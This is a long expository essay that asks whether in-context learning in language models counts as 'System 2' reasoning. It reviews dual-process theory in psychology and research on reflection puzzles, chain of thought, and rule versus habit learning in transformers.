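# Is in-context learning System 2 reasoning? Dual-process accounts and the evidence

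## What do "System 2" and "in-context learning" mean?

In-context learning (ICL) occurs when the content of a prompt enables a language model to do something it would otherwise do badly or not at all, without changing the model itself. The prompt might contain a few examples of a task, an instruction, or a manual. Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thought into two kinds, usually called System 1 (automatic) and System 2 (deliberate). Some AI researchers liken ICL to System 2, and others classify it as System 1. They disagree partly because the labels have more than one meaning in psychology.

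### Dual-process theory

The contrast between intuition and reflection is ancient, but its modern form in the study of reasoning dates from the 1970s, when the British psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans were studying what is now called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick exactly the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. About 10% of people get it right. Most pick A alone, or A and 3, which are the symbols the rule mentions. When they explain their choices, they appeal to the logic of the task, not to matching symbols. Wason and Evans took this gap between choice and explanation as a sign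 of two processes.

In 1996 Steven Sloman described another version, in which an associative system and a rule-based one run in parallel and can leave a person with two contradictory beliefs at once. Keith Stanovich collected about a dozen such theories in 1999 and introduced the generic labels System 1 and System 2, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous. In Kahneman's version, fast processing supplies a default answer, which slower reflection may replace. Güss and Powell (2026) still count the theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology.

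Researchers came to describe the two systems with long lists of attributes. System 1 was fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative and automatic; System 2 was slow, serial, conscious, rule-based and controlled. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) shortened these lists. They also returned to the terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, because "system" wrongly suggests that each type has a single place in the brain. They define Type 2 processing by two features. It needs working memory, the small general-purpose store in which a person holds and manipulates a few items at once, as when adding up a bill in the head. It also involves what they call cognitive decoupling, which is keeping a supposition separate from one's present beliefs so that one can reason about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. Type 1 processing is autonomous,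 meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it needs little working memory. For example, a practised reader cannot look at a word without reading it. They treat the other attributes, including speed and consciousness, as correlates that are often but not always present.

The best evidence for the distinction comes from tasks that set belief against logic. Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people in 1983 whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument ran: no nutritional things are inexpensive; some vitamin tablets are inexpensive; therefore some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. It is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe, and 56% accepted it. Another ran: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. It is invalid, its conclusion is obviously true, and 71% accepted it. (For valid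 arguments with believable conclusions the figure was 89%, and for invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions 10%.)

So far this shows only that two influences compete. Evans and Stanovich review more telling experiments, in which people had to answer quickly or hold something else in memory at the same time. Logical accuracy fell, and belief influenced answers more. If the extra burden had merely made the task harder, we would expect more guessing, not a shift towards wrong answers that fit people's beliefs.

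### The quarrel over the two types

Critics object that the attributes do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six two-way attributes allow 64 combinations, of which a strict two-system theory would permit only two. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that nobody has ever shown consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability to correlate, and that psychology should give the typology up. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (Kaj Sotala, 2019) repeats one of their examples, the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? "Ten cents" comes to mind at once, though the answer is five. People cannot stop that response from arising, so it is uncontrollable, as System 1 is supposed to be, but it arises only in someone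 trying to solve the problem, so it is also intentional, as System 2 is supposed to be.

Defenders reply that this attacks a theory they do not hold. Stanovich and Toplak (2012), in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, complained that critics had mistaken lists of descriptive terms for a claim that all the terms must apply together. Gordon Pennycook, with De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson, gave Melnikoff and Bargh a similar answer, arguing that a single dichotomy is enough. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, replied that a defining feature has no predictive value if it correlates with nothing else, and they quoted passages in which the same defenders still describe Type 1 as fast and Type 2 as slow.

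The quotations make a fair criticism, but the charge that nothing follows from the narrower theory seems too strong. If deliberate reasoning depends on working memory, then loading working memory should impair it selectively, and the belief experiments support this prediction. Under the narrower theory, however, we can't infer the type of a process from its speed or from whether anyone is aware of it. Deliberate thought can be quick and casual, and Evans and Stanovich list "fast, therefore Type 1" among the common fallacies.

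A correct answer to a hard question doesn't prove that a person or model deliberated, either. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) reviewed the research and found no solid evidence that some answers are beyond the reach of intuition. Bago and De Neys had already reported evidence that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem can be intuitive.

### One small prompt

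Suppose someone gives a language model this text to continue:

```
strawberry → red
banana → yellow
plum →
```

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the list at each position by combining it with information from earlier positions and then doing a further calculation on the result. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward, determine how each layer does this. The model then uses the list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and "purple" should be among the most likely. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

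The two lines about strawberries and bananas are demonstrations, input-output pairs that serve as examples of the task. They make a colour the obvious continuation of "plum →", which could otherwise just as well be followed by a price or a French translation. This is ICL because the demonstrations change the output without changing the model's weights, so their effect disappears when they are removed from the prompt.

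In-weight learning (IWL) would produce the same behaviour through training. A developer would run the model on many fruits and their colours, measure the error of each prediction, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough training, the model would complete "plum →" with "purple" in every future session, without any demonstrations in the prompt.

The example is also ambiguous. The fact that plums are purple isn't in the prompt, so the model must have learned it in training, and the demonstrations may only have indicated which stored fact to produce. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) notes that models sometimes perform a task accurately even when the answers in the demonstrations are random. In such cases the model has probably recovered a task from training and learned nothing new. If a prompt paired fruits with invented labels,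 the model would have to learn the labels from the prompt.

A model can answer the plum prompt directly, by producing "purple" at once, or it can use a chain of thought. In a chain of thought, it first writes out steps, for instance that each line pairs a fruit with its usual colour and that ripe plums are purple, and then gives the answer. Each written token requires another forward pass, which takes in everything written so far, so the amount of step-by-step computation can grow with the length of the text. A one-token direct answer uses a single pass through the layers, however hard the question is.

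Researchers differ on how broadly to define ICL. Most theoretical work has concentrated on demonstrations like those above, or like the example that Lampinen and colleagues use, in which "hello" is paired with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", and the model must supply the match for "goodbye". Lampinen and colleagues propose a much broader definition, in which training on any kind of sequence will produce some form of ICL as long as earlier material helps predict later material. More exactly, the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence so far must do better than the best one that sees only the current item and its position. Their definition includes following instructions, playing a role, extending a series of measurements, and working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big.

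Inferring the relation between inputs and outputs and applying it to a new input resembles solving an analogy problem (Paris is to France as London is to what?), and some analogy problems take people effort. Working out what a pronoun refers to usually takes no effort. If both are ICL, there is little reason to expect all ICL to fall under one of the two systems.

### Two meanings of "slow"

In theories of reasoning, System 2 is called slow because it takes longer to reach an answer, working through steps in a limited working memory. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published handbook for engineers, applies this sense to machines. Roitman classes language models as System 2 because they generate text token by token, whereas System 1 models reach a decision in one or a few passes. Applied literally, this criterion would also count reciting a nursery rhyme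 as deliberation, because the words are produced one at a time.

In theories of learning, "slow" describes how long something takes to acquire, so the habit system is the slow one. Smith and DeCoster (2000), in *Dual-Process Models in Social and Cognitive Psychology*, start from two memory systems, one that gradually extracts general regularities from experience and one that can quickly store a single new event. Once the first system has learned an association, a familiar cue brings back the response without effort, which is what they mean by automatic thought. For example, touch typing takes months to learn, after which each keystroke takes a fraction of a second. People can learn the rules of a new card game in a minute, but they have to concentrate to play the first few hands.

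People learn habits slowly and use them quickly, but they learn new rules quickly and apply them slowly. Language models do not follow this pattern.

| | Acquisition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Human habit | Slow, over many repetitions | Fast |
| Human explicit rule, newly learned | Fast, sometimes from one telling | Slow and effortful |
| IWL with direct answering | Slow, over many training steps | One forward pass for a one-token answer |
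| ICL with direct answering | Fast, from one prompt | One forward pass for a one-token answer |
| ICL with chain of thought | Fast, from one prompt | Many forward passes |

ICL with direct answering is hard to classify because it is as quick to acquire as a rule and as quick to use as a habit. Someone thinking about learning will notice the quick acquisition and call it System 2, while someone thinking about reasoning will notice the quick use and call it System 1.

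In Smith and DeCoster's model, effortful thought can retrieve its rules from either memory system, so quick storage does not by itself make a process deliberate. And if speed is only a correlate of automatic processing, quick use does not make a process automatic.

### Five tests

A better comparison is based on what the process does. Five tests cover most of what psychologists have meant by deliberate thought, but they aren't equally important. Evans and Stanovich include working memory in their definition of Type 2 processing, and reuse follows closely from decoupling. In their theory, the main job of Type 2 processing is to override a default. The number of steps and the presence of a stated rule are correlates, so passing either of those tests alone would be weak evidence of deliberate thought.

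1. Does the process rely on a limited working memory? In people, a second task that fills working memory damages deliberate reasoning and largely spares habit. The counterpart in a model would be a store that runs out as more items compete for it, while well-trained responses survive. The prompt is a doubtful candidate for that store, since all of its text stays available to every later pass.

2. Does the process take more sequential steps on harder problems? A chain of thought can lengthen. A single forward pass cannot, although a harder problem might draw on more of its layers.

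3. Does the process yield a rule that the model can state and apply to new material? For the plum prompt, that would mean naming the relation (fruit to colour) and extending it to vegetables. The statement alone is weak evidence. People in the selection task also state a rule, and it is not the one that guided their choice.

4. Does the process override habit? Suppose a prompt pairs strawberries and tomatoes with "blue" and then asks about cherries. Training favours "red", and the demonstrations favour "blue".

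5. Can the model reuse the result for other purposes? A person who accepts, for the sake of a game, that red things count as blue can do more than label the next cherry. She can say which fruits now match the sky, notice that ripe tomatoes and blueberries have become the same colour, and drop the whole supposition when the game ends.

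## How have researchers matched in-context learning to the two systems?

Researchers usually compare ICL with the two systems on one or two of these features. Some look at how a model acquires a task, and others look at how it produces an answer. They have reached four different positions.

### Learning from the prompt as System 2

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Process Learning*, match in-weights learning to System 1, because it supplies memorised responses to familiar inputs, and one form of in-context learning to System 2, because it works flexibly on unfamiliar ones. They draw the comparison only "in loose analogy" to Kahneman.

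They have structural ICL in mind. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which holds what the model learned about that word in training. To test for structural ICL, researchers replace one or more embeddings with random numbers and check whether the model can still do the task. A person can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without having seen either word before. A model that does this with random embeddings must be relying on the structure of the sentence. The plum prompt fails the test because a model can't name the colour of a plum when the embedding for "plum" is random. The analogy therefore leaves out much of what people usually call ICL.

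Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The Dynamic Interplay Between In-Context and In-Weight Learning*, extend the comparison to ICL in general. They contrast slow human learning by trial and error with quick learning, in which people infer rules from what they see or hold in working memory. For example, an expert violinist who picks up a mandolin for the first time may quickly infer how its strings are tuned. ICL resembles quick learning because it needs only a few examples and works through the network's momentary activity, which is how neural-network models of the prefrontal cortex represent working memory. They list "System 2 versus System 1" as only one of several related contrasts, alongside controlled versus automatic processing and rule-based versus procedural learning.

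This position predicts that ICL should succeed when a short rule governs the examples and struggle when no simple rule does. ICL should also recombine what it has learned, so that a model that knows where a blue elephant and a red alligator belong on a grid can place a blue alligator. Finally, a network that already gets its answers right from the prompt should store little in its weights, because training changes weights in response to errors and the network makes few. Russin and colleagues' own experiments largely fit these predictions, although they trained some of their networks on tasks chosen to encourage that behaviour.

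They concede that one may prefer to call ICL a kind of inference and not a kind of learning.

### A single pass as System 1

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) argue in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* that a model can't revisit its starting assumptions or try out an alternative within a single forward pass, because it has no short-term memory to do this with. So they describe the models of their day as System 1 thinkers, at least "on the surface". A chain of thought can supply the missing memory, much as a notepad does for someone multiplying large numbers. On this view, a series of automatic steps can add up to deliberation. Demonstrations without written reasoning can only improve the automatic step, so in-context learning with direct answering stays in System 1.

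Surveys of reasoning models make a similar distinction. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likens GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to System 1, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through problems step by step before answering, to System 2. It lists ICL among the abilities of the first group, but it also lists chain of thought there, so it is classifying models rather than individual answers. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) classifies tasks instead, and gives associative language tasks as an example of System 1 tasks that models easily solve from a prompt. Some earlier papers took a different view, and *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) cites ones from 2020 and 2022 that credited language models with System 2 capabilities.

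If chain of thought supplies the deliberation, a model that answers directly should make the quick mistakes that people often make on certain puzzles. Writing out the steps should prevent these mistakes, and they should return when an experimenter forbids written steps.

### The cognitive reflection experiment

Hagendorff and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They used the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles that includes the bat-and-ball problem. The originals had probably appeared in the models' training data, so they prepared 50 new versions of each of three types:

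- A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. How much is the camera? (Tempting: 40 cents. Correct: 20 cents.)
- If 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4? (Tempting: 4 hours. Correct: 7 hours.)
- A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When is the cave half full? (Tempting: day 30. Correct: day 59.)

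They also gave the puzzles to 500 people, and excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other help.

| | Correct | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 95% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

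The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense, such as GPT-1's "a lot". Larger models increasingly gave the tempting wrong answers instead, and the largest GPT-3 models gave them more often than people did. This was some progress, because a model has to process part of the question correctly to make that kind of mistake.

Tempting wrong answers became rare with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-3.5 also wrote out its reasoning in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in about 85%, so the written steps could explain the change. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues first told davinci-003 to use algebra. Its tempting answers fell by 51 percentage points, but fewer than half of those became correct answers, and the rest became other mistakes. They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. Both stopped writing out steps, but ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not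 change significantly and ChatGPT-4's fell by only seven percentage points.

So written steps helped davinci-003 a good deal, but they can't explain most of ChatGPT's success. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that the newer models had well-developed intuitions, possibly from meeting many similar puzzles in training. (OpenAI had published too little about that training for them to check.)

They then tried to produce such intuitions in davinci-003 through ICL, by placing solved puzzles of the same type in its prompt. Accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples on the jacket puzzles, from 12% to 92% after seven on the doubling puzzles, and from 0% to about 78% after thirty on the price puzzles. They classed all these gains as improvements in System 1.

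These gains are less impressive than they look because a model can solve every jacket puzzle by repeating the duration in the question, and every doubling puzzle by subtracting one from the total. It may have learned these shortcuts without learning why they work.

Trick questions such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" can't be answered with such a formula. On these, davinci-003 accepted the false premise 72% of the time, even though it gave the right fact when asked for it separately. With ten or more solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 18% to over 64%. The examples probably made the model more likely to use facts it already had, rather than teaching it new ones about whales.

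### Better intuition or hidden deliberation?

If a model immediately answers "20 cents" to the camera puzzle, training on similar puzzles may have made the right answer as automatic as the wrong one used to be. *ThinkSum* (2022) compares this to how repeated deliberation becomes intuition in people, and suggests that larger models similarly do at once what smaller ones could not do even step by step.

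The model may also have worked out the answer without writing anything. For example, an early layer could subtract $1 from $1.40, and a later one could halve the remaining 40 cents. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this implicit reasoning and compare it to silent thought. They define it as reasoning in which the model produces a series of internal states from the question, then produces the answer from the question and those states. This definition is broad, because every forward pass produces internal states. To distinguish deliberation from intuition, researchers have to show that the states contain intermediate results and that the answer depends on them.

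Before running their experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues assumed that models lack the machinery for internal System 2 processes, so any answer without written steps had to come from something like System 1. Their accuracy figures can't test this assumption about the architecture, because ChatGPT-4 would have counted as a System 1 thinker whatever its score. Towards the end of the paper, they leave open whether the models' success reflects logical intuitions or deliberate reasoning.

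Some later evidence also complicates the notepad picture. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted strings of spaces, full stops and other filler just before a model had to answer. The filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the network more positions to compute at. Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in a small model with 1.7 billion weights. Larger models gained much less, and very long strings of filler ruined performance in almost every case.

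So extra computation can help even without written steps, but this falls short of hidden deliberation. A model processes inserted filler in parallel, which adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the longest possible chain of steps before the answer stays the same. Lanham and colleagues had also found in 2023 that a model did worse when filler replaced its chain of thought.

Bago and De Neys's evidence on the bat-and-ball problem showed the same ambiguity in people. Psychologists use deadlines to separate intuition from deliberation, but deadlines have no equivalent within a single forward pass, so researchers have to look inside the network.

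### Two routes to one answer

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, accept that direct answering is wholly implicit but deny that a chain of thought makes an answer wholly explicit. They study tasks in which a model must infer a rule from demonstrations. They think that when a model reasons in writing, it states the rule and then applies it, as the usual account holds, while a second process, much like direct answering, also affects the result.

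Their formula for answering with a chain of thought shows why this is possible. Leaving out the instructions, which are the same throughout, the probability of a piece of reasoning *r* followed by an answer *y* is

$$p(r \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid r, x, D)$$

where *x* is the new input and *D* the demonstrations. The second factor contains *D* as well as *r*. When the model finally answers, the demonstrations are still in its prompt, and they can influence the answer without passing through the reasoning.

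If a model uses both routes, it should sometimes state the wrong rule and still answer correctly. Long written reasoning should also weaken the implicit route, because it puts more text between the demonstrations and the answer. Zheng and colleagues report evidence of both effects. However, they count a correct direct answer as a success of implicit reasoning. Like Hagendorff and colleagues, they assume that whatever a model does without writing is not deliberate, and neither group's experiments test that assumption.

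### Extrapolation directed by the context

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose that language models work by context-directed extrapolation. The model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. They reject the two descriptions of language models that they find most common, which are that a model merely emits statistically likely text and that large models have developed advanced general reasoning.

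Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues base their main argument on ICL. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model will answer 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model is doing more than repeating familiar text. But it has to draw on ordinary addition, which it learned in training, and the examples show exactly how to modify the result. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues add that models can continue patterns made of random tokens, but do so less well when those tokens were rare in training. They also review the main theories of how ICL works, some of which treat it as Bayesian inference and others as a kind of training carried out inside the forward pass. They argue that under all of these theories, ICL depends on what the model learned in training.

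Their scale of reasoning, which comes from education rather than dual-process theory, runs from remembering through understanding and applying to creating. They place language models no higher than understanding. A student who has learned what a verb is and can pick out familiar verbs is understanding. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in an undescribed language is applying, because nobody has told her which generalisation to make. In ICL, they say, the user makes the generalisation by choosing the examples. They say instructions and chains of thought also steer the same extrapolation, including in reasoning models. On this account, ICL is neither a habit that runs regardless of context nor deliberate reasoning.

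If the thesis is right, performance should drop when a task keeps its structure but departs from the familiar version. In one cited study, GPT-4 solved at most 35.6% of a set of block-stacking problems, while people solved 78%. When the researchers replaced the names of the blocks and moves with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved none of the problems without an example and 2% with one. Later models can't be assumed to score as low, though Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues maintain that o1 and R1 still have the same weakness.

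A drop of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems. People also reason worse when the material conflicts with what they know, as they did with the syllogisms about vitamins and cigarettes, but psychologists don't conclude that people can't deliberate. The thesis also needs an independent measure of how far a task lies from the training data. Without one, a defender can explain any success or failure by deciding afterward whether the task was close enough to the data.

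### Where the positions disagree

The meaning of the labels also depends on what researchers apply them to. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, apply them to whole written answers. They compiled 2,000 questions, each with a System 1 and a System 2 answer, and trained models to prefer one or the other. For a question about whether a fasting diet works, the System 1 answer cites celebrities in great shape, and the System 2 answer is that scientific evidence is needed. They edited the answers to nearly equal length, about 82 and 84 tokens on average. Both kinds of answer therefore take about the same number of forward passes to generate, and "System 1" here refers to a style of argument.

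The plum prompt shows how much depends on the choice of object:

| | What they class | "Purple" at once | "Purple" after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | A way of learning | Outside the analogy | Outside the analogy |
| Russin and colleagues | A way of learning | Rule-based | Rule-based |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | One pass, or a series of them | System 1 | Resembles System 2 |
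| Zheng and colleagues | The route to an answer | Implicit | Explicit and implicit |
| Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues | The source of the ability | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |

Russin and Hagendorff can both be right about "purple", because Russin classifies how the model learned the task and Hagendorff classifies how it produced the answer. The same applies to davinci-003's rapid improvement on the jacket puzzles, so further experiments with those puzzles would not settle which label is correct.

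Other disagreements do depend on evidence. Hagendorff and colleagues hold that a single pass through the model cannot contain deliberate steps, but Li, Fu and colleagues think it can contain several steps of reasoning. Researchers can investigate this by looking for intermediate results in the model's layers and altering them. People who equate written reasoning with System 2 are right only if that reasoning produces the answer, and Zheng and colleagues say it often does not.

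Russin and Tayyar Madabushi both accept that ICL depends on earlier training, but they disagree about how far it can generalize. If ICL resembles human rule learning, a model should be able to infer a simple rule and apply it to combinations that no example has shown. If it only extrapolates from familiar patterns, this ability should weaken as the rule and the items it applies to become less like anything in the training data.

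## Does learning from the prompt resemble human rule learning?

Psychologists can distinguish rule learning from habit learning by changing the order of the examples, without measuring speed or awareness. When people learn to sort lines into two categories that a simple rule separates, such as short and long, they learn better from blocks, where the examples of one category come before those of the other. When no simple rule separates the categories, they learn better from a random mixture. In 2016, Noh and colleagues found an advantage of d = 0.47 for blocks on rule-based categories and d = 0.33 for mixing on the others, where d is the difference between the average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. These effects are modest. With d = 0.47, a random person from the better group outscores a random person from the other group about 63% of the time.

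Dual-process theorists explain the pattern with two learning systems. One tests hypotheses about the rule, which is easier to spot when examples come in blocks. The other needs no rule and adjusts its responses a little after each example. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025), the published version of their study, Russin, Pavlick and Frank set out to produce both effects in a single network, through ICL where there is a simple rule and IWL where there isn't.

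### Sorting lines

Their lines have eight possible lengths and eight possible orientations, which makes 64 items. In the rule-based condition, one feature decides the category, so short lines might be A and long lines B. In the rotated condition, the boundary runs diagonally and both features matter. A line might belong to A if its length and orientation numbers add up to less than nine. The network received 32 labelled items, 16 from each category, either in blocks or mixed, and was tested on the other 32.

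Russin and colleagues first tested IWL alone by training a new transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a single sorting task. After mixed training it got nearly all the studied items right. After training in blocks it got only half right, because learning category B had erased what it learned about category A. This catastrophic forgetting happens because both lessons use the same weights. So IWL alone works better with mixed training for both kinds of category, whereas people learn better with mixing for only one.

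Russin and colleagues then used metalearning to give a network the ability to learn from its prompt. They trained it on so many different tasks that it learned how to learn a new one. Each of 12,000 sorting tasks used two features from a pool of 200 and assigned the labels A and B at random. Memorising the answers to one task would not help with the next, so the network had to use the labelled items in its prompt. Every training task had a one-feature rule, and every prompt presented its items in blocks. They then froze the weights and tested the network on new tasks, so anything it learned about them had to come from ICL.

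| Categories and order | IWL alone, studied items | ICL alone, new items |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, blocks | 50% | 99% |
| Rule-based, mixed | 100% | 89% |
| Rotated, blocks | 50% | 71% |
| Rotated, mixed | 98% | 63% |

In-context learning did better with rules than without them, and better when examples were blocked than when they were mixed. The 71% accuracy on rotated categories doesn't show that the network learned those categories. If the diagonal boundary splits the items evenly, a rule based on one feature classifies about three quarters of them correctly, so the network may have been applying the only kind of rule it was trained on.

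Finally, they let the metalearned network change its weights while it learned a new task. On rule-based categories trained in blocks, it answered correctly almost from the start, and its weights changed little. On rotated categories, it made many errors, and its weights changed a lot. By the end, it classified 100% of the studied items correctly after mixed training and 62% after blocked training, so catastrophic forgetting had returned.

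The formula for training error shows why successful ICL leaves the weights almost unchanged. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L = -\log p$$

and the pressure to raise the right answer's score is 1 − *p*. A network that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 feels a pressure of 0.01. At 0.5 the pressure is fifty times larger.

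The network's match with people is looser than it first appears, because Russin and colleagues used a different measure for each effect. For rule-based categories they measured accuracy on new items before any weights changed, and for rotated categories they measured accuracy on studied items after training. When the network trained further on mixed rule-based examples, in-weight learning soon made up for the weaker start. Both effects do occur in one network, but a stricter comparison would use the same measure for both.

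### Placing coloured animals

In 2022, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield tested whether people could combine two rules by asking them to learn where 25 coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined one coordinate and species the other. Participants studied only nine of the animals, which filled one row and one column, and had to infer the positions of the other 16. Forty-seven of the 58 participants who studied the row and the column in separate blocks succeeded, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw the same kind of examples mixed together.

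A network with IWL alone learned the nine studied animals perfectly from a mixture, but it failed on the other 16 whatever the order. It had in effect memorised a list. After metalearning on 12,000 grids, again all with simple rules and blocks, a network with frozen weights placed every new animal correctly. (Russin and colleagues left out training runs that had not learned to learn from the prompt, so this figure describes the successful runs.)

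They also gave the task to the language models GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, neither of which had been trained on such grids. The prompt contained only the nine examples and a query, and the models answered directly.

| Grid and order | Metalearned network | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, blocks | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Rule-based, mixed | 23% | 83% | 79% |
| Rotated, blocks | 0.4% | 24% | 0% |
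| Rotated, mixed | 0.2% | 24% | 1% |

A random guess would be right 4% of the time, so both language models were recombining what they had learned about colours and species. This goes a good way towards meeting the half of the test that requires applying a rule to new material. The other half requires stating the rule, which nobody asked the models to do. Both language models also did better with blocks, although with only 80 answers per condition, GPT-3.5's improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

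The choice of examples also had similar effects on people and models. In another condition of the original study, the nine examples came from the grid's two diagonals. Along a diagonal, colour and species change together, so it is hard to tell which controls which coordinate. People, the metalearned network and both language models did worse with these examples than with examples from a row and a column.

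The task doesn't show whether a model takes more sequential steps on harder problems, because every query needs the same two pieces of information, one about the colour and one about the animal, and a network could retrieve them in parallel. To test for sequential steps, an experimenter would have to lengthen the chain of inferences and measure how the model's performance changes.

### Why order matters to a network

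Mixing the examples lowered the metalearned network's accuracy from 100% to 23%, a surprisingly large drop and much larger than people showed. People see the animals one at a time and have to remember them, so a block can help by keeping related examples close together in memory. A transformer has all nine examples in its prompt whatever their order. If the network had learned that colour gives one coordinate and species the other, shuffling the examples should have made little difference.

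The blocking advantage arose because the metalearning tasks always came in blocks. When Russin and colleagues repeated the metalearning with mixed examples, the new network learned equally well from blocked and mixed examples. They concluded that in their setup the blocking advantage "is not an inherent property of ICL per se". Their main experiment shows that one network can display both human patterns, but not that ICL must display them.

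The network's preference for rules also depended on its training. The rotated grid follows a rule too. If *c* and *a* are the positions of a colour and an animal in their lists, rotating the grid by 45 degrees puts the coloured animal at

$$(c + a,\; a - c)$$

apart from a shift to avoid negative numbers. This is short enough to write on one line, but it is unfamiliar. When Russin and colleagues metalearned a network on rotated grids, it solved new rotated grids from the prompt and did poorly on the ordinary ones. The blocking advantage moved to the rotated grids as well. So ICL in these networks favours rules that resemble those in training, whether or not people would call them simple. This is what Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues would predict if ICL is extrapolation from familiar patterns.

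Russin and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody chose the training text of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 to encourage a blocking advantage or a preference for certain rules, yet both appeared. They suggest that people tend to put related examples next to each other when they write, so a model trained on their text learns to make inferences from neighbouring examples. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that small transformers made fewer errors on a new compound task when the prompt covered its subtasks first.

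They add that the origin of the human effect is uncertain. People may learn well from blocks because of the structure of the brain, including its limited working memory, or because of the statistics of their experience. Even people's familiarity with certain features could come from experience, since everyone grows up treating colour and species as separate properties. They argue that, whatever the origin, their network shows how an advantage for blocks on some tasks can coexist with an advantage for mixing on others.

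That is enough to defend the network as a model of human behaviour, but it makes the blocking advantage poor evidence about how ICL works. If the advantage comes from the arrangement of human writing, a language model could show it without testing hypotheses or holding anything in a limited memory. The stronger evidence that ICL resembles rule learning is that models placed animals they had never seen, though this comes from two 2023 models and one small grid.

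The experiments also separated two kinds of order that normally go together in human learning. Examples can come in blocks within a prompt, and training can come in blocks across weight updates. The metalearned network generalised well when the prompt was blocked, but it forgot earlier material when its training was blocked and it was making large errors. It could therefore do well with a blocked prompt and mixed training. A person studying a series of examples cannot separate the two orders in this way, because the same experience fills working memory and changes the brain's connections.

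### Flexibility and retention

If successful ICL leaves the weights mostly unchanged, a network that learns easily from its prompt should retain little once the prompt is gone. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly preventing a network from using some of the examples in its prompt while it trained on a new task. The more examples they blocked, the more slowly the network learned, the more errors it made, and the worse it did on new items. But it also stored more in its weights and did better when they later removed all the examples. Adding random noise to the information drawn from the prompt had the same effects.

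People show a similar trade-off. They learn associations faster when they have only a few to learn at a time, but often retain them better when they have more. Brain recordings also show weaker signals of prediction error when there are fewer associations to learn. In other experiments, people who had identified a hidden rule showed weaker error signals and generalised the rule better.

Blocking out examples resembles loading a person's working memory, but Russin and colleagues imposed the limit themselves, so their result does not show that ICL relies on a limited store. Any process that depends on the prompt would be unable to use information the researchers removed. A test of working memory would leave the prompt intact and add competing material. Russin and colleagues cite work in which transformers trained on human memory tasks developed an effective capacity limit that was not built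 into their design, but they did not look for such a limit in their own networks.

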